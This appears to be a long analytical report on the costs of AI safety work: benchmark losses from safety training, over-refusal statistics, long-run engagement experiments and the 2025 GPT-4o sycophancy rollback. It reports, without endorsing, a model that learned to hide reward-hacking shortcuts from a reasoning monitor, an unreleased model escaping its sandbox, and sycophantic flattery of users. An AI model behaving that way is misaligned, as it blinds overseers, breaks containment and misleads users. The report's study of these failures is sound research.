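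### How the choice of task changes the answer

Sun and colleagues applied the same safety training to two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and then *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The safety data contained 10,000 examples. The table shows the tax in points on each of six general benchmarks.

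| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | Recognising helpful, honest and harmless answers | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 3.2 | −4.0 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with deliberately confusing wording | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 12.4 | 24.0 |

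Llama's GPQA score rose after safety training but its IFEval score fell sharply, so a researcher who used only one of these benchmarks would conclude either that the training had improved the model or that it had badly damaged it. Both models had been through their developers' instruction training before Sun and colleagues began, so none of these figures includes any loss from that earlier stage.

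Averaging the benchmarks does not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues summarise each model with an average gain, which works out as the mean percentage change across ten benchmarks, the six above and four that measure safety. Qwen's average gain is 34%, even though all six of its general scores fell. About 31 of those 34 percentage points come from WildChat, a safety test on which its score more than quadrupled, from 16.0 to 65.8. Without WildChat, the average gain is about 3%. The six general benchmarks alone show an average loss of 21%, mainly because the SimpleQA score fell from 3.3% to 0.5%, a drop of less than three points but a relative loss of 84%. Sun and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the average alone.

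It makes sense for a company to weight each type of request by how often its users make it. Suppose users make only two kinds of request: exam-style questions, where Qwen lost 1.4 points, and requests with precise instructions, where it lost 12.4. For the same model and training, the weighted tax is 2.5 points if nine in ten requests are exam-style and 11.3 points if nine in ten contain precise instructions.

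#### Why some skills suffer more

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the loss to interference. At each training step, an algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters would most improve its answers to the safety examples. That direction of change is called the gradient. Some of the same parameters also support other skills, so a step that improves safety can damage them. Their method takes small samples of general data, calculates the directions that affect general skills, and removes that part of each safety step:

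*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

*g* is the safety gradient, and the columns of *U* are the directions to protect. *U*ᵀ*g* measures how far the safety step moves along each protected direction, and the subtraction cancels that movement. The remaining step, *g*′, still improves safety but should leave the protected skills roughly unchanged if the step is small.

For Qwen, the method raised the IFEval score after safety training from 51.9 to 64.0, close to the original 64.3. Safety scores stayed about the same, but the MMLU score fell by another 1.5 points. The result also depended on which skills the method protected. In a test using only the second training stage, protecting helpfulness did little for factual accuracy, while protecting truthfulness restored most of it but lowered the IFEval score. Engineers therefore have to decide which skills matter before they can reduce the tax, and the method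 will look especially good on a benchmark that happens to test the protected skills.

#### The marking scheme and the random seed

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, took unusual care to distinguish real losses from noise. The study shows how much the effects of one training procedure can vary. However, it used preference training on questions about company filings, not safety training, so its numbers are not estimates of the performance lost to safety training.

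Yuan trained a small Qwen model eight times with different random seeds, rewarding correct use of software tools and long, detailed answers. Each of three tests had 160 items:

- When the model had to extract a company's stock ticker, the section and the filing date from a passage, accuracy changed by −0.55 points.
- When it had to write a request to a software tool in a set format, accuracy changed by −3.52 points.
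- When it had to sort a question into one of five categories and reply with only the label, accuracy changed by −30 points.

Yuan decided in advance to treat a change as negligible only if the data ruled out a loss or gain of more than five points. This is stricter than the usual standard of "no significant difference", which can mean only that the test was too small. Extraction met Yuan's standard, and the other two tasks did not. The sorting task may have suffered most because training had rewarded long answers and the task required a bare label, but Yuan points out that three tasks are too few to establish this.

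A strict marking rule would have made the loss look much larger. Partway through training, the model began writing section names in a different form, such as "1" for "Item 1". Average accuracy on extraction, the one skill that training had left intact, was 61.6% with strict matching and 98.8% when Yuan counted both forms as correct.

Chance in the training run can also affect estimates of the tax. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, varied one setting of preference training in three older 7-billion-parameter models. Near certain values of the setting, Mistral-7B's average logic score was positive with one random seed and negative with another. Accuracy on a benchmark of school maths problems peaked at a value where the average logic score was just below zero. The logic score came from only three questions, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general. Still, an estimate of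 the tax from a single training run may reflect the random seed rather than the effect of the training method.

### Computing, money and time

Points on a test are hard to compare with money. Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing that the aligned model needs to match its score from before alignment. If it has to generate two answers for every task and pick the better one, it uses twice as much computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, the extra computing is 30%. Leike's essay gives 40% for this case because it also counts the first answer. The conversion works only if extra attempts can restore the lost performance, and a model that has learned to refuse a request may refuse it every time.

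Leike's other two taxes, development and time to deployment, do not appear in benchmark scores. Safety training can take very little computing. Huang and colleagues trained their model in 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. Preserving performance can take more. In one comparison by Sun and colleagues, protecting general skills lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data, the older remedy, took 4 hours 5 minutes and weakened the safety gains in most of their tests. For a large developer, staff, data and testing probably cost far more than these training runs.

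The delay from alignment can shrink with practice. Aligning InstructGPT took nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, the process took about three because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike expected this trend to end once models could do work that people struggle to check, since developers would then need new methods.

By OpenAI's own account, delays increased in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described reviews that a model must pass before staff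 can use it and again before release, and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases.

A before-and-after benchmark comparison would miss this delay, because the model gets the same score whether it comes out in June or September. But not all of the delay is necessarily a cost of safety work. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Better containment might have prevented that pause. To estimate the time tax, the company would need to compare its actual release date with the date it would have achieved without the safety work, allowing for any time it would have lost to incidents.

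How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. AI systems that do alignment research do not have to compete for customers, so Leike thinks they could bear a much higher tax than a commercial product. If such research cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that figure to only 11%.

### Refusals on test sets and in real traffic

Huang and colleagues illustrate their measure of harm with a question asking what "the f word" is in Spanish. The original reasoning model answered correctly, and the automated moderator flagged the answer as offensive. Huang and colleagues treat answering as a clear violation of the safety rule. After SafeChain training, the model still answered, but with the wrong word. A refusal would have counted as a safety benefit, though a translator or language student might reasonably consider it a loss. The study measured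 only reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, so it would not have recorded that loss.

Other benchmarks do test for wrongful refusals, but their labels can be confusing. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that similar names often refer to different measurements. A "refusal rate" can be the share of harmful requests that a model declines, where higher is better. An "over-refusal rate" is the share of safe requests it declines, where lower is better. Other refusal scores reward a model for abstaining when it is uncertain or for following medical ethics. Of the benchmarks, 165 were in English only, so a company could easily miss a filter that refuses too much in Hindi or Portuguese.

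Even a well-designed refusal test cannot show how often a model refuses requests in real use without information about what people ask. In the invented example below, the test set contains equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, while real traffic is almost entirely ordinary requests. In both settings, the model declines 95% of harmful requests, 10% of suspicious-looking harmless ones and 0.02% of ordinary ones.

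| Type of request | Test set | Refused | Real traffic | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 475 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 500 | 50 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 994,000 | 199 |
| Share of harmless requests refused | | 10% | | 0.07% |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | | 9.5% | | 42% |

The test set greatly overstates how often the model refuses harmless requests and greatly understates how often its refusals are mistakes. The two columns measure different things, so neither is more accurate. A product manager worried about the average user would look at the 0.07%. A hospital whose staff make many of the suspicious-looking requests would care more about the 10%, because most mistaken refusals involve those requests.

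The same arithmetic applies to safety filters, separate programs that check a request or an answer. A filter may add a small delay and some computing to every request, including the 99.4% that are ordinary. Additions too small to notice on a thousand-question test can be large over a billion messages. To report a filter's drawbacks in full, a company would need three figures from live traffic: the added computing, the added waiting time, and the share of harmless requests blocked, broken down by type of user.

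Taking test questions from real conversations makes the mix of topics more realistic but doesn't capture what happens after the model responds. WildBench, for example, draws on more than a million logged conversations between people and chatbots, but scores a single response to each task. If a model refuses, such a test records only that refusal, whether the user then rephrases the question successfully or gives up.

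### When a safety score overstates the benefit

A model can get a perfect score for avoiding harmful answers by refusing everything. Solanke describes a benchmark called NESSiE that guards against this by pairing a task in which the model must withhold information with one in which it must provide information to someone with permission. The model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. Suppose a model handles 80% of each kind of task correctly. It passes 80% of the pairs if its failures on the two kinds occur in the same pairs, but only 60% if they occur in different pairs. Separate scores for safety and helpfulness would be the same in both cases, so a company that looked only at those could think its policy worked much better than it did.

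Training can also change the evidence used to measure safety. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which looks like a large improvement if shortcuts are counted by reading that reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the model had partly learned to leave them out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

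In the benefit formula, the harm *H* was the number of shortcuts the model took, while a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have counted the shortcuts it mentioned. The two numbers were fairly close before the training, which then widened the gap. The comparison therefore became least reliable when someone would have used it to judge whether the intervention worked. Google could detect the problem because it had a way to identify shortcuts that did not depend on the model mentioning them.

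### From a model's score to a product's safety

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a broader objection. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is everything the company builds around it (instructions, memory, search, tools and the interface) and *C* is the setting, including who uses it and who supervises it. Their example is a medical assistant. One hospital passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. Another uses the same model but requires it to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The two systems behave differently, and no test of the model alone could predict which one is safer.

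Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders score 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of real use, such as asking for clarification and keeping track of what a user said earlier. None measured whether an answer helped the user check it, for example by citing sources or stating uncertainty. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model worked. The coders agreed closely, but they scored what the benchmarks measure, not how well benchmark scores predict behaviour in use. The features come largely from research on human–computer interaction, and the researchers accept that a list from another field would have produced a different audit.

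They then tested three models with four sets of surrounding instructions, 180 conversations in all. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on that feature from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every set. The difference between the models is more informative than Claude's increase, since the instructions asked for the behaviour, though each combination had only about 15 conversations. A company that tests a safety instruction on one model cannot assume that it will have the same effect or cost after an upgrade.

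One objection is that companies already measure deployed systems directly, through usage data and A/B tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks measure whether the company is meeting its own goals, but may not show whether users can check what they are told. Usage data would still reveal many drawbacks that benchmarks miss, such as people leaving after repeated refusals.

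Benchmarks are cheaper than live data, give comparable results across companies, and let a researcher change one thing at a time. Huang and colleagues could attribute the gap between 30.9 and 7.1 points to the choice of safety data because they kept the starting model and training settings the same. Yuan could train eight copies and try two marking rules on the same answers. Running those comparisons on the public would have taken months and exposed people to plainly broken versions. A benchmark can also reveal a 24-point drop in instruction-following before any user encounters it.

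A company can also easily narrow some of the gap between model and product by running its benchmarks on the complete product, with its own instructions and filters switched on, and weighting the questions to match the requests it receives. It can add harmless requests that its filters are likely to block, then repeat the test on models trained with several different seeds. These tests would give a much better estimate of how the product's answers change on the first day, but they would not show how people respond to those answers over the following months.

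## How effects on users change over months

Demoting clickbait reduces clicks the same day, but any gain in users' trust takes weeks to build. A two-week test therefore captures nearly all of the loss and only the start of the gain. When a filter blocks harmless requests, the slow effect may instead be a further loss, in which case a two-week test understates the total loss.

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper from Microsoft, divide an effect into two parts. Without their terms for the season and the starting level, the effect in a user's *t*-th week with the change is

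effect(*t*) = τ + δ(*t*)

Here τ is the effect in the first week, and δ(*t*) is *user learning*, the part of the effect that comes from the user's experience of the product since then. δ starts at zero. The total effect reverses if δ has the opposite sign to τ and becomes larger in magnitude.

### Why users react slowly

Some learning is getting used to a change. People click on new things because they are new, which experimenters call a *novelty effect*. Microsoft once replaced the Outlook.com button on the MSN home page with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase in clicks on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that confused users kept clicking in the hope of reaching Outlook.com, then tried the neighbouring button to see whether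 it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more people.

A *primacy effect* makes a change look worse in its first days than it will later, because regular users are slow with a new layout until they learn it. A warning screen might slow people down in its first week and hardly at all after that.

Trust probably takes longer to change. In early 2011, Microsoft deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million Bing users worse search results for 47 days by switching them to an older ranker whose nDCG was about three points lower (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*). Almost every query had at least one different result in its top ten, although many kept the same top three.

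For the first three days, users with the worse results started more search sessions than the comparison group. Their sessions then declined, and the gap became statistically significant after almost two weeks. Over the whole test, they were active on 0.335% fewer days. The average time between a user's first and last active day was about 11 days in both groups, so people were using Bing less often rather than abandoning it. Other measures showed the problem from the first day, as users needed over 2% more queries per session and fewer of their queries led to a page where they stayed for more than 30 seconds.

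Song and colleagues conclude that people worked harder at first and then lost confidence. They examined about 10,400 users, from both groups, who first searched for one of some 450 badly affected queries after the third week. Among those who got the worse results, daily sessions fell by 5% within days and by as much as 20% at the lowest point. The share of their queries that only named a site they wanted to reach, such as "facebook", rose from around 40% to as much as 64%. They seem to have kept using Bing for easy searches and taken harder questions elsewhere. The researchers selected this small group after the fact, so the size of these drops is a poor guide to the effect on the average user.

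Users' behavior after tests ended is better evidence that they had learned something. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a 47-day experiment, possibly the same one, after which Microsoft gave both groups identical results. The gap in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In another test, users who had a very bad experience because of a bug had not fully recovered three months after the test ended. If people had been reacting only to the page in front of them, both gaps would have closed immediately.

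Another reason effects on retention appear slowly is that a user has to pass up several chances to return before a weaker habit shows in the data. A subscriber who pays monthly may decide only once a month whether to stay. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects on retention measures such as daily active users are especially likely to change in size after a typical test ends.

The best measurement of such a drift comes from Pandora, an American music-streaming service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising, and the group with the most adverts heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest. By the final month, each additional advert per hour had reduced listening time by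 2.08% and the number of days people listened by 1.91%.

A one-month test would have found about a third of this effect. The gap between the groups widened for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. Only 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from active listeners using it on fewer days, and 40% came from people who did not listen at all in the final month. Even a long test would have missed most of the loss if it had measured only the length of listening sessions.

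Effects can also drift for reasons other than learning. Sigerson and colleagues list seasons, running out of the best items, and "pull-forward", in which people do now what they would otherwise have done later. The people in the data can also change. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that anyone with many days of exposure after a short test is probably a loyal user, so a trend over days of exposure may partly reflect which users remain.

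### A half-life of one month

Staff at the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users has a half-life of around one month. In other words, the effect reaches half its final size after a month, three quarters after two months, and so on:

share of the final effect reached by day *t* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

With a one-month half-life, 28% of the eventual effect has appeared by day 14. A test that averages over all 14 days captures only about 15%, because almost none of the effect has appeared in the first days. The one-month half-life is a rule of thumb from people who run these tests. No published data supports it, and it can't hold everywhere. It implies that an effect would be 94% complete after four months, but Pandora's kept growing for about a year.

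Suppose a feed loses 0.5% of its daily active users as soon as it demotes clickbait, and growing trust eventually adds 1%, with half of the remaining gain arriving every 30 days. The effect on day *t* is then −0.5% + 1% × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30)).

| Day | Gain from trust so far | Effect on that day | Average effect since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.15% | −0.35% | −0.42% |
| 14 | 0.28% | −0.22% | −0.35% |
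| 30 | 0.50% | 0 | −0.22% |
| 60 | 0.75% | +0.25% | −0.04% |
| 90 | 0.88% | +0.38% | +0.08% |
| 180 | 0.98% | +0.48% | +0.26% |

The last column matters because many companies' tools display a running average. Sadeghi and colleagues define a test's estimate this way, as the mean of all the differences so far. In this example, the running average stays negative until about day 69, well over a month after the daily effect turns positive.

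An analyst cannot use the day 14 reading to distinguish this change from one that causes a permanent loss of 0.22% and no later gain. The first loss is shrinking and the second is not, but Kohavi and colleagues explain why the trend rarely reveals this difference in the first days. Even when a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that will contain 95% of results after three weeks. If that first result is a loss, the running average drifts back towards zero as data accumulate, which looks like a recovery. Their example is a graph that climbs steadily from a loss over four days, taken from a test in which both groups had exactly the same product.

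They add that feature owners are often too ready to believe in such a recovery. A safety team whose demotion has just reduced the number of user sessions has an obvious motive to believe that the number will recover.

A longer test removes much of this noise from a measure such as click-through rate, but not from sessions per user, because differences between users grow as the sample grows. In 31 days of data, Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user hardly narrowed. To measure a small effect on return visits, a company needs more users in the test as well as more time.

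### Losses that became gains

Facebook ran one of the longest known tests of quality signals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it removed several quality terms from the ranking for a randomly selected group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout". These terms included the penalties for clickbait and for "adsfarm" content, apparently pages that exist mainly to show adverts. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active. The quality terms therefore reduced activity slightly in the short run but increased it in the long run.

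The one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document from 2019. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book about Facebook by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for it. In *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview about the book, Horwitz says he worked from more than 20,000 pages of unredacted company documents and could contact the people behind the research. The two-year result is therefore probably well sourced, but outsiders can't check the size of the decline or its margin of error.

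The treatment may also have changed over those two years. Sigerson and colleagues point out that many long experiments compare products that companies keep updating. If Facebook added or strengthened quality terms after 2019 and withheld those changes from the same group, part of the reversal would come from the later changes rather than from users slowly reacting to the original terms.

YouTube reported a faster reversal after it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. The account comes from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in a book on business goals by John Doerr, an early investor in Google. Goodrow was in a position to know, but a success story in a business book is weaker evidence than a published experiment,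 and the size of the gain is again not reported.

A third case involves notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first. The team suspected that happier users would eventually use the app more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended higher than with the normal number of notifications. The quoted passage includes a chart but no percentages or sample size.

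The early loss may have been partly avoidable. Meta (2022) describes a later Instagram model that estimated how much each notification would change a user's behaviour, instead of how likely the user was to click on it. People who were about to open the app anyway would click on a notification but did not need one. Using this model, Instagram sent far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

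Among the published cases, the three clearest reversals have no figure for the later gain, while the two experiments with detailed data, from Bing and Pandora, do not show a significant reversal. Pandora's effect grew in the same direction throughout. Bing's users started more sessions for three days, but Song and colleagues found no significant difference in sessions until almost two weeks in, when users were starting fewer. The early rise could have been noise of the kind Kohavi and colleagues describe.

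A loss in one measure and a gain in another is also not a reversal, though people sometimes call it one. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos purely to maximise clicks and began to include watch time. It reported a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term increase in retention, but clicks may never have recovered, and retention may have been rising from the start.

### Quality and engagement

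The effect of a quality change can reverse sign only if low-quality posts attract more engagement in the short run and drive users away in the long run. The evidence for the short-run effect is quite good. Many of the practitioners Cunningham and colleagues consulted reported large negative correlations between quality scores and engagement. The relationship was strongest for sharing, especially of posts reshared through long chains, and some practitioners found it stronger for political and health content.

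Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. A 2019 analysis inside Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. But engagement and quality do not always conflict. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that attracted engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

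Data from a live feed can exaggerate the conflict between engagement and quality. Suppose a ranker adds a post's predicted engagement to its quality score and shows only posts whose total exceeds a threshold. A low-quality post needs very high engagement to appear, while a high-quality post can appear with much less. The lower-quality posts people see would then tend to have higher engagement, even if quality and engagement were unrelated among all the posts available. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, but their participants felt there was often enough other evidence to infer a real conflict.

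There is less evidence that low quality eventually drives people away. Participants generally believed that many quality signals increase long-run retention. Most platforms give these signals substantial weight in ranking, which suggests that they accept some loss of engagement in return. But they may do this for reasons other than retention, such as pressure from advertisers, regulators and app stores, or a belief that it is right. This report has already described most of the public experiments that followed users long enough to test the effect on retention.

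Regret is a plausible explanation, because readers cannot tell that a clickbait article will disappoint them until they have opened it. YouTube has said that viewers were getting frustrated with misleading titles, and that it responded by recommending such videos less often and by measuring satisfaction, partly through surveys, instead of views. If frustration makes people open an app less often, retention will fall long after their clicks have raised the ranker's score.

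### How often the sign changes

Most of the experts at the workshop did not consider sign reversals a common problem. They agreed that the public literature probably overstates how common they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story than a stable effect. The experts had access to years of unpublished results from 15 platforms, so their judgement deserves considerable weight. Sigerson and colleagues also cite published support for this view, including an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which waiting two months instead of two weeks would usually have led to the same launch decision.

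An effect can keep its sign while its size changes substantially. In a Pinterest test, badges increased daily active users by 7% soon after the test began and by 2.5% in the long run. When YouTube recommended a wider variety of videos on its home page, the increase in daily viewers grew over more than four months. Such changes in size could alter a decision that depends on whether a negative effect exceeds some limit.

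The strongest evidence that effects don't often reverse comes from Microsoft. Kohavi and colleagues could not find an experiment there in which novelty or primacy had turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. Significant losses and gains more often grew over time. They therefore saw little value in extending a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks, and recommended moving on to the next idea.

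This is a serious objection to dismissing a two-week loss as temporary, but Microsoft's count includes a reversal only if the effect is significant both times, in opposite directions. With a margin of error of 0.25 percentage points, the clickbait example's −0.22% on day 14 would not be significant, while its +0.38% on day 90 would be, so the count would leave out a real reversal of that kind.

Ending a test early, like dropping a change after a poor offline score, prevents the collection of evidence that could show the decision was wrong. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms are especially likely to end obviously bad treatments early, which leaves more long-run data on gains than on losses. There is therefore less long-run data on safety changes that appear to cause losses.

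Kohavi and colleagues expected some gains to reverse over time. When a bug in a Bing experiment produced very poor search results, queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and the adverts were more useful by comparison. They called these improvements clearly short-term and compared them to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. They concluded that Bing should judge experiments mainly by sessions per user rather than by queries or revenue alone. Choosing a better measure can prevent some reversals, because the short-term effect on a measure closer to the company's long-run goal is more likely to have the right sign.

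The workshop named three situations in which reversals are more common. The first is a change to content quality or relevance signals, for which the evidence cited is mostly the Facebook, YouTube and Bing experiments. The second is aggressive monetisation in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is pricing on services where some customers book further ahead than others, so a short test covers only some of the bookings a new price will affect.

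Companies choose which results to publish, so it is hard to estimate from those cases how often early losses reverse. Suppose a company tests 200 quality changes that each show a loss after two weeks. It extends 20 of the tests, five turn positive, and it publishes two of those five. Readers see two reversals and no failures. The reversal rate among the extended tests is 25%, but the teams probably extended the changes they had most faith in, as Facebook's notification team did. Among all 200, the rate could be anything from 2.5%, if none of the other 180 would have recovered, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

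Companies also have more reason to publicize quality changes that increased use than ones that reduced it. A post about how fewer notifications led to more use is good publicity and encourages other teams to try something similar, while a post about a clickbait penalty that permanently reduced watch time would please neither investors nor safety campaigners. The published cases are therefore good evidence that reversals can happen after quality changes, but poor evidence that they usually do. Sigerson and colleagues think reversals are rare, but say that systematic public evidence for that view is scarce too.

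### Which safety changes resemble quality changes

Among safety changes, demoting clickbait has the best claim to the quality exception, because two of the published cases tested something very close to it. The user who no longer sees the post is the one who would have regretted opening it, and the feed can show them something better instead. In Facebook's holdout, the clickbait and "adsfarm" terms had the largest effects, so even that experiment provides less support for other quality terms.

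Misinformation and hostile political posts fit less well because, although they annoy some readers, others enjoy them and never feel misled. The harm may fall on people who do not use the service at all, so demoting these posts could permanently reduce use among the readers who enjoy them and still be worthwhile for everyone else. Whether the loss in use reverses would depend on how many readers regret what they saw.

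Giving up engagement-based ranking altogether seems to cause a large drop in use that lasts even as people get used to the change. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds, and that these users' time spent and retention stayed lower for months or years. In one Facebook trial, time spent was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the trial ended. According to a 2022 paper, users in a long-term chronological group that Twitter started in 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts per day. The Twitter group also had a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8% higher than other users, so these feeds were not necessarily safer.

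None of the reversals that Sigerson and colleagues cite involves an age limit or a chatbot's refusals, and there are reasons to expect both to behave differently. An age limit removes people from the product, so they cannot learn to trust it by using it. If all daily users are equally active and an age check excludes 2% of them, the rest would have to visit about 2% more often to make up for the loss. That increase is at least four times the size of the early effects at Facebook and YouTube. The loss could also grow if excluded teenagers' friends follow them to another service. A company may gain parents' trust or face fewer lawsuits, but a test that compares users' activity would not measure those benefits. The case for an age limit therefore has to rest mainly on the harm it prevents.

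Softer protections for teenagers are harder to classify. Like Facebook's year-long test, a limit on night-time notifications might make the remaining notifications more welcome. But Facebook kept the notifications it considered most relevant, whereas a night-time limit would block those too.

Users notice a refusal immediately, whereas they may not notice a demotion. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user gets nothing in exchange, and repeated refusals may have an effect more like Pandora's adverts, where each one is a small irritation and the loss grows as people return less often. Refusals could also build trust if users come to believe that the chatbot's answers are more careful. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many refusals are mistakes. If irritation had the larger effect and the one-month half-life for feeds also applied to chatbots, a loss that had reached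 0.1% on day 14 would eventually grow to about 0.36%.

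## Short tests and longer trials of chatbots

Flattery poses the opposite problem to refusals, because users may enjoy it at first and be harmed later. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the new version did well in offline evaluations and an A/B test. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model praised and agreed with people far too readily, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*.

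### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI refines its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

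For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Employees came to call the best performer HH. Four of them said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters published the size of the difference, the number of users or the length of the test.

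The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand and thought it felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user. Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style, while three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the people deciding had good metrics and an unfavorable impression from the testers, and they chose to launch. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April.

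Complaints started immediately. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was only a partial fix. It restored a version from late March, known as GG, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. That loss would have been a performance tax in Leike's sense.

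Each of OpenAI's checks had a different blind spot:

| Check | What it covered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up reward | Whether people who voted liked an answer | Whether the answer was honest or good for them |
| Tests of single changes | Each change by itself | The combined effect |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Sycophancy, for which there was no launch test |
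| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Harm from agreeing with an ordinary user |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences, return visits | Why people preferred HH and came back |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | The size of the problem, so their doubts carried little weight |

Some of these gaps were easy to close. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance but had not made their work part of its launch process, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

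A longer A/B test might not have helped. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Some people in severe distress were using ChatGPT for many hours a day. In a test of return visits, they would have counted among its most satisfied users, however long the test ran.

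The A/B test may also have measured the average user's preferences correctly. The people who complained online were the most vocal users, not a random sample, and most of the people who tried HH may have liked it. If so, OpenAI's mistake was to treat users' preferences as evidence that the update was good for them. The result also suggests that replacing HH with a less flattering version would, at least at first, reduce the number of users who return each day. This would be a real loss, although nobody outside the company knows its size.

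### The "Code Orange" memo

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley said the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

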